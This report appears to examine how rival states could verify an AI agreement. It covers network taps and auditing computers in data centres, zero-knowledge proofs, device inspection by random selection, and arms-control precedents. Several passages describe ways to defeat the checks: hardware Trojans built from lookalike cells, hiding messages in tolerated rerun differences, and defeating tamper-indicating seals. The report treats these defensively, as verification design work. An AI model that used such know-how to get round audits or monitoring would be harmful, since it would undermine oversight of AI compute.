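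A 6502 chip is far too slow to serve as a network tap. It runs at about a million clock ticks per second, while a 400-gigabit link carries 50 billion bytes per second, or 50,000 bytes per tick. In the auditing environment, though, it could compare answers with their recalculated versions. Comparing an 8,000-token answer, at four bytes per token, would take about a second, so a dozen chips could make a million comparisons a day while untrusted modern hardware did the heavy calculation.

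No arms-control treaty has used any of these systems. Their record is more encouraging for the taps, which do one fixed job, than for the auditing environment, which has to run new programs on very large models. A modern AI server is nearly the opposite of the equipment Kouzes and Fuller wanted, which would have a minimal operating system, or none, and no unnecessary functions, because every extra function adds to the cost of authentication.

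One advantage of the AI system is that it can more easily do without a single device that everyone trusts. Each party's computer can receive exactly the same digital data, and computers that correctly follow the same steps will produce identical results. Two radiation detectors usually record slightly different counts, so a small disagreement between them proves little.

### Sharing equipment with a plant operator

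The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, sometimes shares instruments with the plants' operators. Tolk and Zendel (2009) explain why in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*. Automated plants need sophisticated and often expensive instruments inside process areas. Sharing them saves money, reduces the burden on operators and the radiation dose to workers, and can provide data that the agency couldn't get with independent equipment. The agency also has a legal duty to avoid unnecessary duplication.

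The arguments against sharing equipment are mostly about independence. Other parties may doubt conclusions that rest on an operator's instruments, and the agency may struggle to show that the data are genuine. An operator who knows exactly how an instrument performs, or sees its data directly, can defeat it more easily. The extra protection that shared equipment needs can cost more than separate equipment.

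The IAEA therefore sets strict conditions for sharing equipment. A deputy director general must approve each arrangement, and the agency analyses how someone might defeat the shared system. The equipment stays under seal, and the operator can't open it without the agency present, even after a breakdown. Only the agency installs software updates. Operators often ask why the IAEA doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that in many cases the trust operators want would let them alter the equipment or the data.

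Using any network-monitoring equipment that a data centre's owner already has would be the cheapest way to start, but most of the IAEA's objections would apply. The agency also assumes an adversary much like Cankaya's, who has a copy of the equipment to practise on, can make exact counterfeits, and knows everything except the passwords and secret keys.

The IAEA withholds shared measurements until the operator has made its declaration, because the operator could otherwise adjust the declaration to exploit measurement error. This precaution matters even if the inspector supplies the taps, since reruns may have some measurement error, though hashes have none. If an audit tolerates small differences, the host should file its manifest before it learns how large those differences are.

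The agency also worries that an operator who receives shared data will know when the equipment has failed and exploit the failure. Cankaya's design gives the host this knowledge, because the host watches each tap's output to check for leaks. If a tap's output stops, the host knows that nobody is recording that link. The parties could address this by making the link stop whenever its tap stops, but this would interrupt the host's business.

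### The dispute over a mutually trusted chip

In an overview that has also appeared as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Cankaya argues in part that attackers can hide changes to a chip too well. Researchers have made a hardware Trojan by altering only the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, and even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it. One reader replied that analysing the chip's random-number output would expose this attack, but accepted the wider point that attackers are creative.

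A trustworthy processor would also need trustworthy parts around it. A tap on an optical link needs a complex signal processor just to turn light into bits. Cankaya says securing the supply chain for such processors takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when only one government must trust them. The overview therefore recommends that each party distrust every processor it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspection. The only parts that both parties must trust are simple optical parts and enclosures, which they can examine.

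Cankaya's targets are for the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy. The deployment time looks optimistic because it depends on each state already having chips that it trusts, and the overview says this kind of trust takes years to build. According to Rambus, a chip technology company, the US National Security Agency did not publish the first of three planned reports on levels of assurance for custom chips until August 2026. A state with no chip factories would have nothing that meets Cankaya's standard.

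The split between instructor and executor reduces this problem, because only the instructor has to come from a trusted source. A simple chip from an older factory would be enough for the instructor.

A reader of the overview also objected that exact reruns would require companies to freeze and revalidate their whole software stack, from maths libraries to data pipelines, and that this burden would push serious work onto unmonitored hardware. Cankaya answered that repeatable results are already normal when companies run finished models. The reader conceded this but maintained that training is harder. Cankaya had already suggested starting with the use of models and auditing newly trained ones afterwards.

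Another reader pointed out that the parties need at least a mutually trusted way to track chips, since a government could otherwise build data centres that the inspector doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed that this problem is very important but left it out of scope, calling it more political than technical. The gap is serious, but a mutually trusted chip wouldn't close it either unless every AI chip had one.

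Other researchers still see value in making chips that rivals can verify. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveys the ways to attack a chip between design and manufacture, and the available defences. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection and proposes layers of defence, with the strictest checks on the chips where an attack would do the most harm. Neutral third parties would do the verifying, and factories would share data in ways that protect their trade secrets. It would be difficult to find a body that both the US and China consider neutral and that chipmakers will let into their factories.

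This proposal is more compatible with Cankaya's than it first appears. Cankaya objects to general-purpose processors and AI chips, whereas the most important chips in the overview are small ones that hash traffic and compare answers. Strict checks on how factories make these small chips would help the party that relies on them, even if its rival never trusts them.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would build the monitoring into the AI hardware itself. A secure processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure would check how the chip is used and could enforce agreed limits. Much of the installation problem would then move from the data centre to the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that built-in mechanisms could require the parties to evaluate one another's chip designs and test the finished chips.

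The best objection to flexHEGs is that they do nothing about chips that lack them, including those already in data centres. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that verification alone can't physically prevent a violation, and that a determined actor could smuggle chips out of the authorities' reach.

Another drawback of new chips is how long they take to develop. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts the development cycle for verification-grade custom silicon at six to ten years, so a programme that began now would deliver between 2032 and 2036. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that a less ambitious plan, combining narrow-purpose verification hardware with a data centre that both sides have verified, could be ready within a few years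 if governments made a serious effort. An agreement that has to start sooner will need something close to Cankaya's approach, with devices that each party already trusts.

### Replacing the auditing computers with proofs

Cryptography might remove the need for the inspector's computers in the auditing environment. A zero-knowledge proof lets the host show that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result without revealing the data. Formally, the host proves that it knows a secret *w* for which

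*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*

where *C* is a public calculation, *x* is a public input and *y* is the public result. In an AI audit, *w* would include the model weights and the customer's text, and *x* would include the hash from the tap. The proof would show that the secret data matches the hash and that the model really produced the recorded answer. The inspector could check the proof on its own computer at home. Cankaya treats this as plan B, to replace the auditing environment if the technology matures.

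The main drawback is computing time. Cankaya reports that a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or about 108 proofs per chip per day. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, 100 chips working only on proofs could produce about 11,000 a day for randomly sampled requests. If all of them succeeded, the inspector would have 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules.

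For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as much compute, because the compute zkLLM needed grew roughly with the square root of model size. The same assurance would then take 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of the data centre, which is within the 1% target. But this extends the trend a hundredfold beyond the 13-billion-parameter model. The figures also cover only the rerun. Proving that a screening program found no forbidden use would take extra compute, possibly a lot if the screener is a large AI model that reads each conversation several times.

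Rounding is also a problem. Standard proof systems work with whole numbers, but AI chips use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounded results depend on the order of additions. A proof about a whole-number approximation can't confirm the exact output, so the inspector would again have to tolerate small differences in which the host could hide messages. Cankaya calls emulating floating-point arithmetic exactly inside a proof an open and intricate problem. Most proof systems also require the host to publish the model's architecture, which a company may consider a trade secret.

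Peigné and colleagues think they can solve both problems for training with a design that would prove the actual floating-point calculation and keep the architecture private. They expect it to add a single-digit percentage to the cost of training, and estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029. They also list thirteen open research and engineering problems, so that date is better read as a goal than a forecast.

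Their design still requires observing the network between machines, and auditing customer requests would still require taps. A proof can show that the data behind a hash came from an honest calculation, but not that the hash covers everything that crossed the link. Checking that requires a device that reads the host's plaintext traffic. Proofs could therefore remove the need for foreign computers in the auditing environment, but the two sides would still have to agree on who builds the taps.

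## Inspecting devices before they are admitted

When one side builds a network tap or an auditing computer, the other side will want to examine it before it goes near the host's secrets. Each side will also want to be the last to examine it. If the host has the inspector's tap unsupervised overnight, then by Brotz's rule the inspector has to treat it as the host's product. If the inspector then takes it back to examine it privately, the host has to examine it again.

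### Giving each side its own copy

In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012), MacArthur, Hauck and Thron of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, proposed a way out of this loop. They considered a system for measuring secret nuclear items inside the host's facility. The two sides would examine different copies of it, in six steps.

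1. The two sides design the system together, share as much of the construction and testing as they can, and each keep an identical reference copy. Both gain confidence, because each can refuse any part that it doesn't fully understand.
2. The host examines several finished copies and certifies them all. This gives the host confidence in whichever copy the parties end up using.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the measurement and one or more to take home. Both sides seal the remaining copies, which serve as spares. The inspector gains confidence, because the host couldn't know in advance which copy would go where.
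4. The inspector examines the second copy at home with any test it likes, starting with whether the copy matches the agreed design. This gives the inspector more confidence in the copy that stayed behind.
5. The two sides test the chosen copy together in the host's building, which again mainly helps the inspector.
6. They use the chosen copy for the measurement.

The host can accept whichever copy the inspector chooses, because it has already approved them all. The inspector also gets a final private inspection, but only of a duplicate of the system in use.

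The twin is good evidence only while the two copies stay identical. The host has to watch the chosen copy from certification until the measurement. From selection onward, the inspector has to watch both the chosen copy and the one on its way home. Two years earlier, in *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool*, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues had warned against treating random selection as a panacea. Random selection lets the inspector examine the equipment at a convenient time and place, and perhaps reverse-engineer the hardware and software completely, but the inspector then has to guard equipment deep inside another country. They recommended small modules, which are cheaper to duplicate and easier to carry home, though people can lose track of very small ones.

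The procedure is still mostly a plan. MacArthur and colleagues describe Russia's AVNG project as only a partial demonstration of joint development, and they write that the practicalities of random selection "are not well understood". They also saw a problem with step 5, because the test objects would be kilograms of the host's own plutonium, and they could hardly imagine how to place one in the machine without the host knowing which one it was. A tap is easier to test because the inspector can generate its own test traffic.

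A more serious limit is that they assume both governments are committed to the agreement. Cankaya designs for the case in which one is not. In a joint project, a hostile engineer could plant a flaw in the shared design that would then be in every copy.

### Adapting the procedure to foreign devices

In Cankaya's design, the inspector's devices arrive already built, so steps 2 to 4 have to work the other way round. The inspector authenticates the devices in its own factory and brings a batch of them. The host takes some to its own laboratory and destroys them in examining them, and one of the others goes into the building. The inspector's staff guard that one throughout, and the host examines it only while they watch. This lets the host examine its samples as thoroughly as it likes in private, but never leaves it alone with the device that the inspector will rely on.

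If one party chose the unit to install, a dishonest inspector could pick a doctored one, and a dishonest host could pick a lookalike it had slipped into the batch. The parties can use hash commitments to choose a unit at random instead. Each party picks a long random number and gives the other its hash. After exchanging hashes, they reveal the numbers, add them and divide by the number of units, and the remainder identifies the unit. The hashes stop either party from changing its number after seeing the other's, and the numbers have to be long enough to resist a dictionary attack. The party that reveals second could still refuse to reveal its number if it dislikes the result, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a failed inspection.

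The units can't contain secrets if the host may take any of them apart. In their talk slides, MacArthur and colleagues list "no secret keys" among the conditions for both sides. Taps should therefore arrive without signing keys and generate them after installation, as the seismic sensors for the nuclear test ban did. Even without the keys, the host will learn enough from dismantling units to build a replica and rehearse attacks on it.

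The slides also recommend that the two sides share information about access points but not about test procedures. The supplier should know which panels the examiner can open, but not what the examiner will look for inside, because a supplier who knew the tests in advance could design an alteration to pass them.

Timing matters more to the host than to the inspector. In the nuclear version, the inspector can still expose fraud if it finishes its laboratory work weeks after the measurement, but if the host finds a hidden transmitter in one device weeks after admitting an identical one, its secrets may already have leaked. The host should therefore finish its examination before admitting the chosen unit, which stays under seal until then.

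### What random selection can prove

Suppose a supplier brings *N* units that look identical and has altered *m* of them. The host dismantles *k* at random, and the parties install one of the rest, also at random. Assume for now that dismantling an altered unit always exposes the alteration. The supplier succeeds only if the installed unit is altered and none of the *k* dismantled units are.

The calculation is easiest if the parties draw the installed unit first, which doesn't change the odds. The chance that this unit is an altered one is *m*/*N*. If it is, the other *N* − 1 units include *N* − *m* clean ones, and the host has to draw all *k* of its units from those. The supplier's chance of success is therefore

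(*m*/*N*) × C(*N* − *m*, *k*)/C(*N* − 1, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is again the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. With ten units, of which the host dismantles four, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| Altered units | Altered unit installed unnoticed | Alteration found | Altered units only among the spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 66.7% | 22.2% |
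| 3 | 8.3% | 83.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 92.9% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 97.6% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.0% |

With seven or more altered units the supplier can't succeed, because at most three clean ones remain and the host dismantles four.

The supplier's chance of success is highest, at about 11%, if it alters two units. A supplier that fears exposure would do better to alter only one, which lowers its chance of success by about one percentage point but cuts its chance of exposure from 67% to 40%. Even then, the attempt is worthwhile only if the supplier would gain more than four times as much from success as it would lose from exposure. Stealing model weights might bring that large a gain.

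Dismantling more units raises the chance of catching a single altered unit but doesn't make that unit less likely to be installed. If the supplier brings *N* units and *k* of them are dismantled, the chance of catching the altered one is *k*/*N*. Its chance of being installed is 1/*N* whatever *k* is, because every unit is equally likely to be installed. To reduce that chance to 1%, the supplier would have to bring a hundred units, which may be reasonable for a small circuit board but hardly for a rack of AI servers.

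The last column of the table shows the risk from spares. If one unit in the batch has been altered, it ends up in storage half the time. If the site eventually uses all five spares, the supplier's chance of success rises from 10% to 60%. The host should therefore dismantle more units whenever it draws a replacement, or ask for a new batch.

The formula also assumes that the parties install only one unit, while a large site may need hundreds of taps. Suppose the inspector brings 600 and the host dismantles 100 and installs the other 500. A single altered tap then has a five-in-six chance of being installed. If twenty are altered, there is only about a 2% chance that the host dismantles none of them. Sampling therefore gives the host poor protection against an inspector who needs just one leaking tap. It works much better when the inspector samples parts that the host supplied, because the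 host might have to alter many taps to hide a useful share of its computing.

So far the examiner has been perfect. Now let *d* be the probability that dismantling an altered unit exposes the alteration. If the supplier alters every unit, the installed one is certain to be bad, and the supplier succeeds whenever all *k* examinations miss the problem. The chance of that is

(1 − *d*)^*k*

With *d* = 0.1 and four dismantled units, the host's chance of missing the alteration is 0.9^4, or about 66%. The supplier's best plan is now to alter all ten units instead of two. For a 95% chance of finding the alteration, the host would have to dismantle 29 units. If *d* were 0.01, it would have to dismantle 299.

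Even those numbers are optimistic, because they assume each examination has an independent chance of finding a flaw. If every unit has the same flaw and the host's microscope can't show it, every examination will miss it. Random selection is therefore a strong defence against a few doctored units, but a weak one against a subtle flaw that all the units share. A government that controls its own chip factory can easily arrange a shared flaw, so the host needs to know how well its laboratory can detect subtle flaws.

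### Finding altered circuits in a chip

The best public evidence comes from a contest between two teams of researchers. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) assumed that a chip's design was trustworthy and asked whether a laboratory could detect changes made during manufacture or transport. They used four chips from successive generations, with feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres.

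The red team created ten differences between each chip and its design file, at random positions. Some were extra logic cells, which are small standard blocks of transistors, in places where the design had only filler. In others, one type of logic cell replaced another. The four chips had about 3.4 million cells in total, and the red team changed 40 of them. The blue team removed the silicon from the back of each chip by milling and etching, photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope, and used software to compare the cells with the design. Puschner and colleagues reported these results:

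| Chip generation | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the newest chip. Dust or debris caused many of the false alarms, which are manageable because a person can recheck a few hundred cells. The software needed only two to five hours per chip.

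A host can't take *d* directly from this table. The red team placed its changes at random, whereas a real attacker would choose replacements that look like the originals. The experiment also didn't establish whether the misses at 28 nanometres came from poor images or from the cells themselves. A better microscope would reduce misses caused by poor images, but not necessarily those caused by the cells.

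In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) went back to the same images to find out. They looked at vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots on the back of a cell. For each cell type, they lined up 50 examples and kept only the dots that most of the examples shared, which removed much of the noise. They then compared every pair of cell types with the same width but different functions, and scored how many dots matched.

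Every chip generation had at least one pair of logic cells that was almost or entirely impossible to tell apart. The 28-nanometre chip had five pairs with matching dots, while the 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one each. Because the dots match, sharper pictures of the same kind would not solve the problem. Many of the lookalikes are logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. Methods that reveal the silicon's dopants might distinguish some pairs, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and difficult to use across a whole chip.

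They also put lookalikes into the layout of Ibex, a small processor core, replacing two cells in a 28-nanometre version and three in a 65-nanometre version. Each altered design treated every program as if it had the highest privileges, so any program could read keys and other secrets in protected memory. They didn't manufacture either design. Ordinary use would eventually reveal this crude attack, because forbidden requests would succeed. An attack that stayed dormant until triggered would need many more changes. Still, against an attacker who chooses cells this carefully, *d* for this kind of imaging could be close to zero.

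Dorschel and colleagues addressed the problem of lookalike cells by redesigning the 28-nanometre processor without the nine cell types that made up the five matching pairs. Area, timing and power each got worse by less than 0.05%. An attacker could still swap in one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble any cell that belonged in the design. Their detection method also found every change in the original contest, though with many more false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip. An AI agreement could require the chips in taps and instructors to leave out lookalike cells. Suppliers would have little reason to object, since the rule would also help them catch tampering at their own factories.

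Both studies consider only an attacker who tampers with an honest design. But for a unilateral device, the suspect is the supplier, who wrote the design file. Imaging can show that the chip matches the file, but the host still has to check the file itself for a backdoor. People can do this for a small chip with fixed logic, and TrustGuard's checking chip is about the right size. Nobody could do it with the same confidence for a modern AI processor.

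Photographing just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours. The largest AI chips measure about 800 square millimetres, so one microscope working at the same speed would need more than three years for a single chip, and the finer features of a modern chip would require sharper images. Many microscopes could share the work, but the examination would still destroy the chip and leave the host with the problem of the design. The host therefore has to rely mainly on containment for the executors. It can examine the hash processors and instructors properly, especially if they come from an older factory.

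### Checking the unit that goes in

Destructive examination gives the host only indirect evidence about the installed unit, so the host also needs tests that leave a device intact. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), imaging best suits a small set of suspect devices, whereas electrical methods can screen far more. An examiner can record how a chip's power use and radio emissions vary while it runs a fixed task, and run stress tests designed to set off rare triggers.

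For installation, the most useful comparison would be between the chosen unit and the units the host dismantles. The host could record the electrical fingerprints of all ten units in the inspector's presence before the draw. If it finds no tampering in the four units it later dismantles, their fingerprints become a reference for the fifth. A unit with a different circuit might stand out, though normal variation between chips could hide a change of two or three cells. Fingerprints also can't reveal a flaw that all ten units share. Dorschel and colleagues recommend routine electrical testing as a supplement to physical inspection, since electrical tests could miss a hidden switch.

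Chips are only part of a device, and a supplier can make the rest much easier to check. In *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems*, Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001) gave detailed advice for the equipment that Russia was going to build for the Mayak plutonium store. They wanted printed circuit boards with connections that an examiner could trace, rather than hand-wired boards. They said suppliers should disable unused hardware, use identical modules throughout, and hand over the source code, build instructions and compilers. They also recommended a thorough private examination of the system or a duplicate, followed by a check of the system's state before each use.

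They add that without credible equipment, it would be much cheaper for the inspector to just trust the host's declaration about what is in the canister. The same is true of a data centre if the inspector can't authenticate its taps.

### How treaties have handled inspectors' equipment

Arms-control treaties have often let one state examine equipment that another brings in, usually against an agreed list. The list in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1991, was very detailed. According to the US Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol*, an American team on many types of inspection could bring five 30-metre measuring tapes, ten plumb bobs and two cameras with flash. To measure radiation, it could bring two neutron detectors, a small neutron source to calibrate them and 30 spare batteries.

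The host kept control of some of the more sensitive equipment. It supplied the satellite receivers that the inspectors used. A member of the host's escort took the photographs after the inspectors had checked through the viewfinder that the object was in the frame and in focus.

The United States set up its Technical Equipment Inspection programme to check equipment brought by foreign teams. *Technical Equipment Inspection (TEI) Program* (1997) says the programme is meant to provide confidence that the equipment complies with the relevant treaty, is safe to operate and poses no serious threat to national security. In a contract notice, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (2003) asked for help with inspections at points of entry to ensure that equipment was identical to the items on each treaty's certified list. At that time, the programme covered START, the Open Skies treaty on observation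 flights, and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Under the chemical weapons treaty, the Americans examined the international inspectors' equipment in two stages. *Technical Equipment Inspection (TEI) During Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Baseline* describes how an American team travelled to The Hague in the first months of the convention to examine the equipment in the inspectors' warehouse. The team considered safety, the environment and technical security, and certified only some of the equipment for use at American sites. When inspectors later arrived in the United States, officials checked that their equipment was consistent with what the team had seen in The Hague.

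This division of labour would suit AI devices. The host could spend months examining a type of tap before any were due for delivery, then check each arrival more quickly. But the quicker check works only if the host can tell whether two objects are the same. This is easy with measuring tapes but may require destroying the object if it is a chip, which is why the list needs random selection as well.

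The 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, combined the two. The inspecting side brought two identical sets of its equipment for measuring an explosion's yield, and the host chose which set the inspectors would use and examined the other. This is random selection from a batch of two, the smallest possible. If the host's examination were perfect, an inspector who altered both sets would always be caught, and one who altered a single set would succeed half the time and be caught the other half. Those odds might deter a state that valued the treaty, but they are much worse for the host than the 11% from a batch of ten.

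Most of this equipment was portable, and inspectors took it with them when they left. START's permanent monitoring posts at missile factories are a closer precedent for a data centre. Under the US Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol*, the inspecting side had the right to install listed equipment at these sites, including television cameras at the gate, and to store enough spare parts there for continuous monitoring. So a nuclear power has already accepted a rival's electronics on its territory for years at a time. But those devices monitored a factory's exits from outside, whereas taps and auditing computers would handle the host's secrets directly.

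An AI agreement could borrow the form of the START list, but each entry would need much more detail. "One network tap" would be too vague. The entry could include hashes of the chip's layout file and the firmware, a list of the other parts, the banned cell types, and the number of units that the host may destroy. The parties would also need a quick way to revise the list, because a security fix to the firmware would change its hash. The host would be right to refuse the updated tap at the border until both sides had approved the new entry.

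## Transporting the devices and fitting out the room

After the parties have approved a type of device and drawn the unit to install, people have to carry it to the data centre and mount it without leaving either side alone with it. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar task under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles. American inspectors set up a permanent post outside the missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia's Urals, and Soviet inspectors did the same outside a plant at Magna, Utah.

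### From the factory to the rack

Both posts needed electronics from home. The rules for deliveries are in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the two governments signed in December 1989. The Federation of American Scientists has a copy online. A delivery went as follows.

1. At least ten days ahead, the inspector sent the host an inventory. It gave the weight, size and contents of each load and the place where each major item would go.
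2. The host examined the cargo at the airport or at the site, whichever it preferred. Inspectors could watch.
3. After an airport examination, the inspector's staff repacked everything and both sides sealed it.
4. Inspectors could watch every transfer from one vehicle to another. If there was an unexpected delay, they could also watch the cargo inside the vehicle.
5. At the site, the two sides examined the seals together. The inspectors then opened each container in front of the host's escorts.
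6. The two sides checked the contents against the agreed list and signed a joint inventory. Only then could the inspectors start installing.

The inspectors also had to hand over drawings and manuals before each stage of the work, and the host could watch the installation, testing and operation. Equipment that turned out to have functions unrelated to the treaty had to leave the country. Under the treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists also publishes, equipment kept at the airport stayed in tamper-proof containers, in a store that people could enter only when both sides were there with their keys.

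A network tap or an auditing cluster could follow much the same route.

| Stage | Who could alter the device | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector's factory to the border | The inspector | The host's examination, within its limits |
| Examination at the border | The host's examiners | Inspectors who watch, and a working test afterwards |
| Storage | Either side, if it gets in alone | The two-key door and the other side's seal |
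| Road to the site | The host's drivers and escorts | Inspectors who travel with the cargo, and their seal |
| Opening the crate | Whoever handles the contents | The joint check of seals and inventory |
| Mounting in the rack | Either side's technicians | Observers from the other side, drawings and photographs |
| First night in the rack | The host, or a bribed guard | Guards from both sides, cameras and a sealed cabinet |

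If the host and the inspector each seal a crate, each side has only one layer of protection. Either party can open and replace its own seal whenever it likes, so only the other party's seal protects against it. A third party's seal would add a second layer against both.

The parties also need a record that accounts for every minute of the journey, including names, times, serial numbers, seal numbers and photographs from agreed angles. Each side should sign it and keep a copy. If the record has a gap of an hour, Brotz's rule about sole custody applies, and one side has to treat the device as the other's product.

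The INF negotiators planned for such gaps. Inspectors had up to four hours to examine the radiation detectors they kept in containers at the airport. If at least one container was intact and its detector worked, they used that detector. If someone had tampered with every container, they used a detector they had brought with them, once the host had examined it, so the inspection could go ahead without anyone having to prove who had opened the containers. An AI agreement could do the same by keeping spare taps at the border.

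### How well seals work

The INF memorandum used "tamper-proof" in a weaker sense than the word suggests. It defined a tamper-proof container as one with the inspecting side's locks and seals on it, and gave adhesive tape as an example of a seal. According to *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006), a seal is meant only to record that someone got in, not to keep them out.

Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that tested how well seals reveal tampering. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) examined 94 passive and electronic seals, some developed by companies and others by the US government. Most were in wide use. The team learned to defeat all 94, which means getting past a seal without leaving signs that an inspector would notice. Los Alamos National Laboratory (1997) counted 132 successful entries and reported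 that the seals ranged from cheap adhesive tape to expensive optical and electronic devices. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) assessed 198 seals more thoroughly. The team's total later reached 244 designs, about a fifth of which had a role in nuclear safeguards.

In *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* (2006), Johnston adds that every seal can be defeated, and that makers and users typically overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat. The tests measure how well trained people can defeat seals they have studied, not how often an intruder would succeed with a guard nearby. But a government could study the seals just as thoroughly, so the inspector should assume that the host can defeat any seal it has had time to practise on.

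A weak seal is still useful if a cheater has to get past many of them. Suppose each check has only a one in ten chance of revealing an intrusion. A host that has to open 50 crates, each containing a tap, to hide a useful amount of computing would have about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of escaping notice. If it needs to open only one crate, containing part of the inspector's auditing cluster, its chance would be 90%. The 0.5% figure assumes that the chances of detection are independent. A host with a reliable way past one type of seal could use it on all 50 crates, so the inspector should mix several types.

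A conventional seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until someone inspects it, which gives an intruder time to remove that evidence. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) proposes a possible improvement, "anti-evidence" seals, which hold a secret and erase it when someone opens them. The intruder then has to recover lost information, which is harder than repairing damage. A tap's self-erasing signing key uses the same idea.

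### The typewriters in Moscow

Crypto Museum reports that French intelligence found a bug in a teleprinter at France's Moscow embassy in January 1983 and told the Americans. The US National Security Agency (NSA) then replaced the equipment in the American embassy and examined the old machines in the United States. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2023), the KGB had hidden electronics in 16 IBM typewriters at the Moscow embassy and the Leningrad consulate, starting in 1976. The implants copied everything the staff typed and broadcast it at intervals, and the Soviet Union stole secrets this way for eight years.

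The implants were hard to find, even in a laboratory. According to an *IEEE Spectrum* account quoted in Boing Boing's *Ingenious Cold War keylogger the Russians used to bug Selectric typewriters* (2019), the examiners took tens of thousands of X-rays before a technician noticed a small coil of wire inside a typewriter's on/off switch. Charles Gandy, an NSA engineer, believed the coil supplied low-voltage power to something else in the machine.

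The KGB must have had time with each typewriter out of the Americans' sight. In Brotz's terms, the KGB had become the supplier of all 16, but the embassy staff still treated the machines as American. The typewriters still typed, so ordinary use didn't reveal the change.

The Americans could take the typewriters home, but a computer that has worked on the host's model weights will probably have to stay. The inspector therefore has to keep the chain of custody intact from the start.

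### Why the AI designs still need guards and cameras

Cankaya treats seals as a helpful extra layer and assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards watch the system for as long as it runs. This is because nobody can yet prove that a highly capable adversary hasn't touched an unguarded machine, and Cankaya doubts that anyone will be able to soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes the same point more hopefully, saying that many technical methods need years of research but greater physical access can often replace them, and that inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras immediately.

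Guards have to know who enters the building and which devices each person touches, and they have to watch the cables and the outer perimeter. They don't need to understand the chips to do this. Inspectors separately examine random samples of the optical parts, sensors and seals.

Guarding the equipment around the clock takes many people. A year has 8,760 hours and a guard works about 1,800 of them, so each post needs five guards. If each side kept two guards at the door of the auditing environment, each would need ten people. The INF Treaty allowed 30 inspectors at each factory, so ten per side is realistic for one room, but posting guards at hundreds of taps spread around a data centre is not. Cameras, locked cabinets and patrols would have to protect most of the taps instead.

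Guards can also take bribes. Cankaya suggests that the host could require inspection teams with members from diverse backgrounds, who would watch one another.

Cameras also create a risk, because they are foreign electronics pointed at the host's equipment. *Cold War Bugging of Soviet Facilities* (Schneier 2022) describes American bugs in Soviet buildings, some of them attached to security cameras. At Votkinsk and Magna, the two sides had to agree on each camera's field of view. In the auditing environment, a camera could cover the cabinet doors but no screens or indicator lights, and its recordings could stay in an on-site guardroom where both sides can watch them.

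### What the inspectors installed at Votkinsk and Magna

The main building of the Soviet post at Magna arrived by air in late July 1988 as four prefabricated modules, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. American officials inspected them at the airport, and in early October the modules went onto concrete foundations at the site. The American escorts then installed the wiring, backup generators and monitoring equipment with help from the Soviet inspectors. By mid-October, about eleven weeks after the modules arrived, the inspectors were monitoring traffic from their own building.

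The host's staff therefore did much of the work on the inspector's equipment, which was tolerable because the inspectors were there too. The same arrangement would suit network taps, since a data centre's owner won't want foreign technicians unplugging live cables. The host's technician could make the connections while the inspector's technician watches and checks each one against the drawing.

At Votkinsk, the Americans' list included infrared sensors to measure vehicles, wire loops to detect them, television cameras, traffic lights, gates and computers. It even gave the model of each printer. The host could examine the inspectors' radios at any time to check that they worked on only one agreed frequency.

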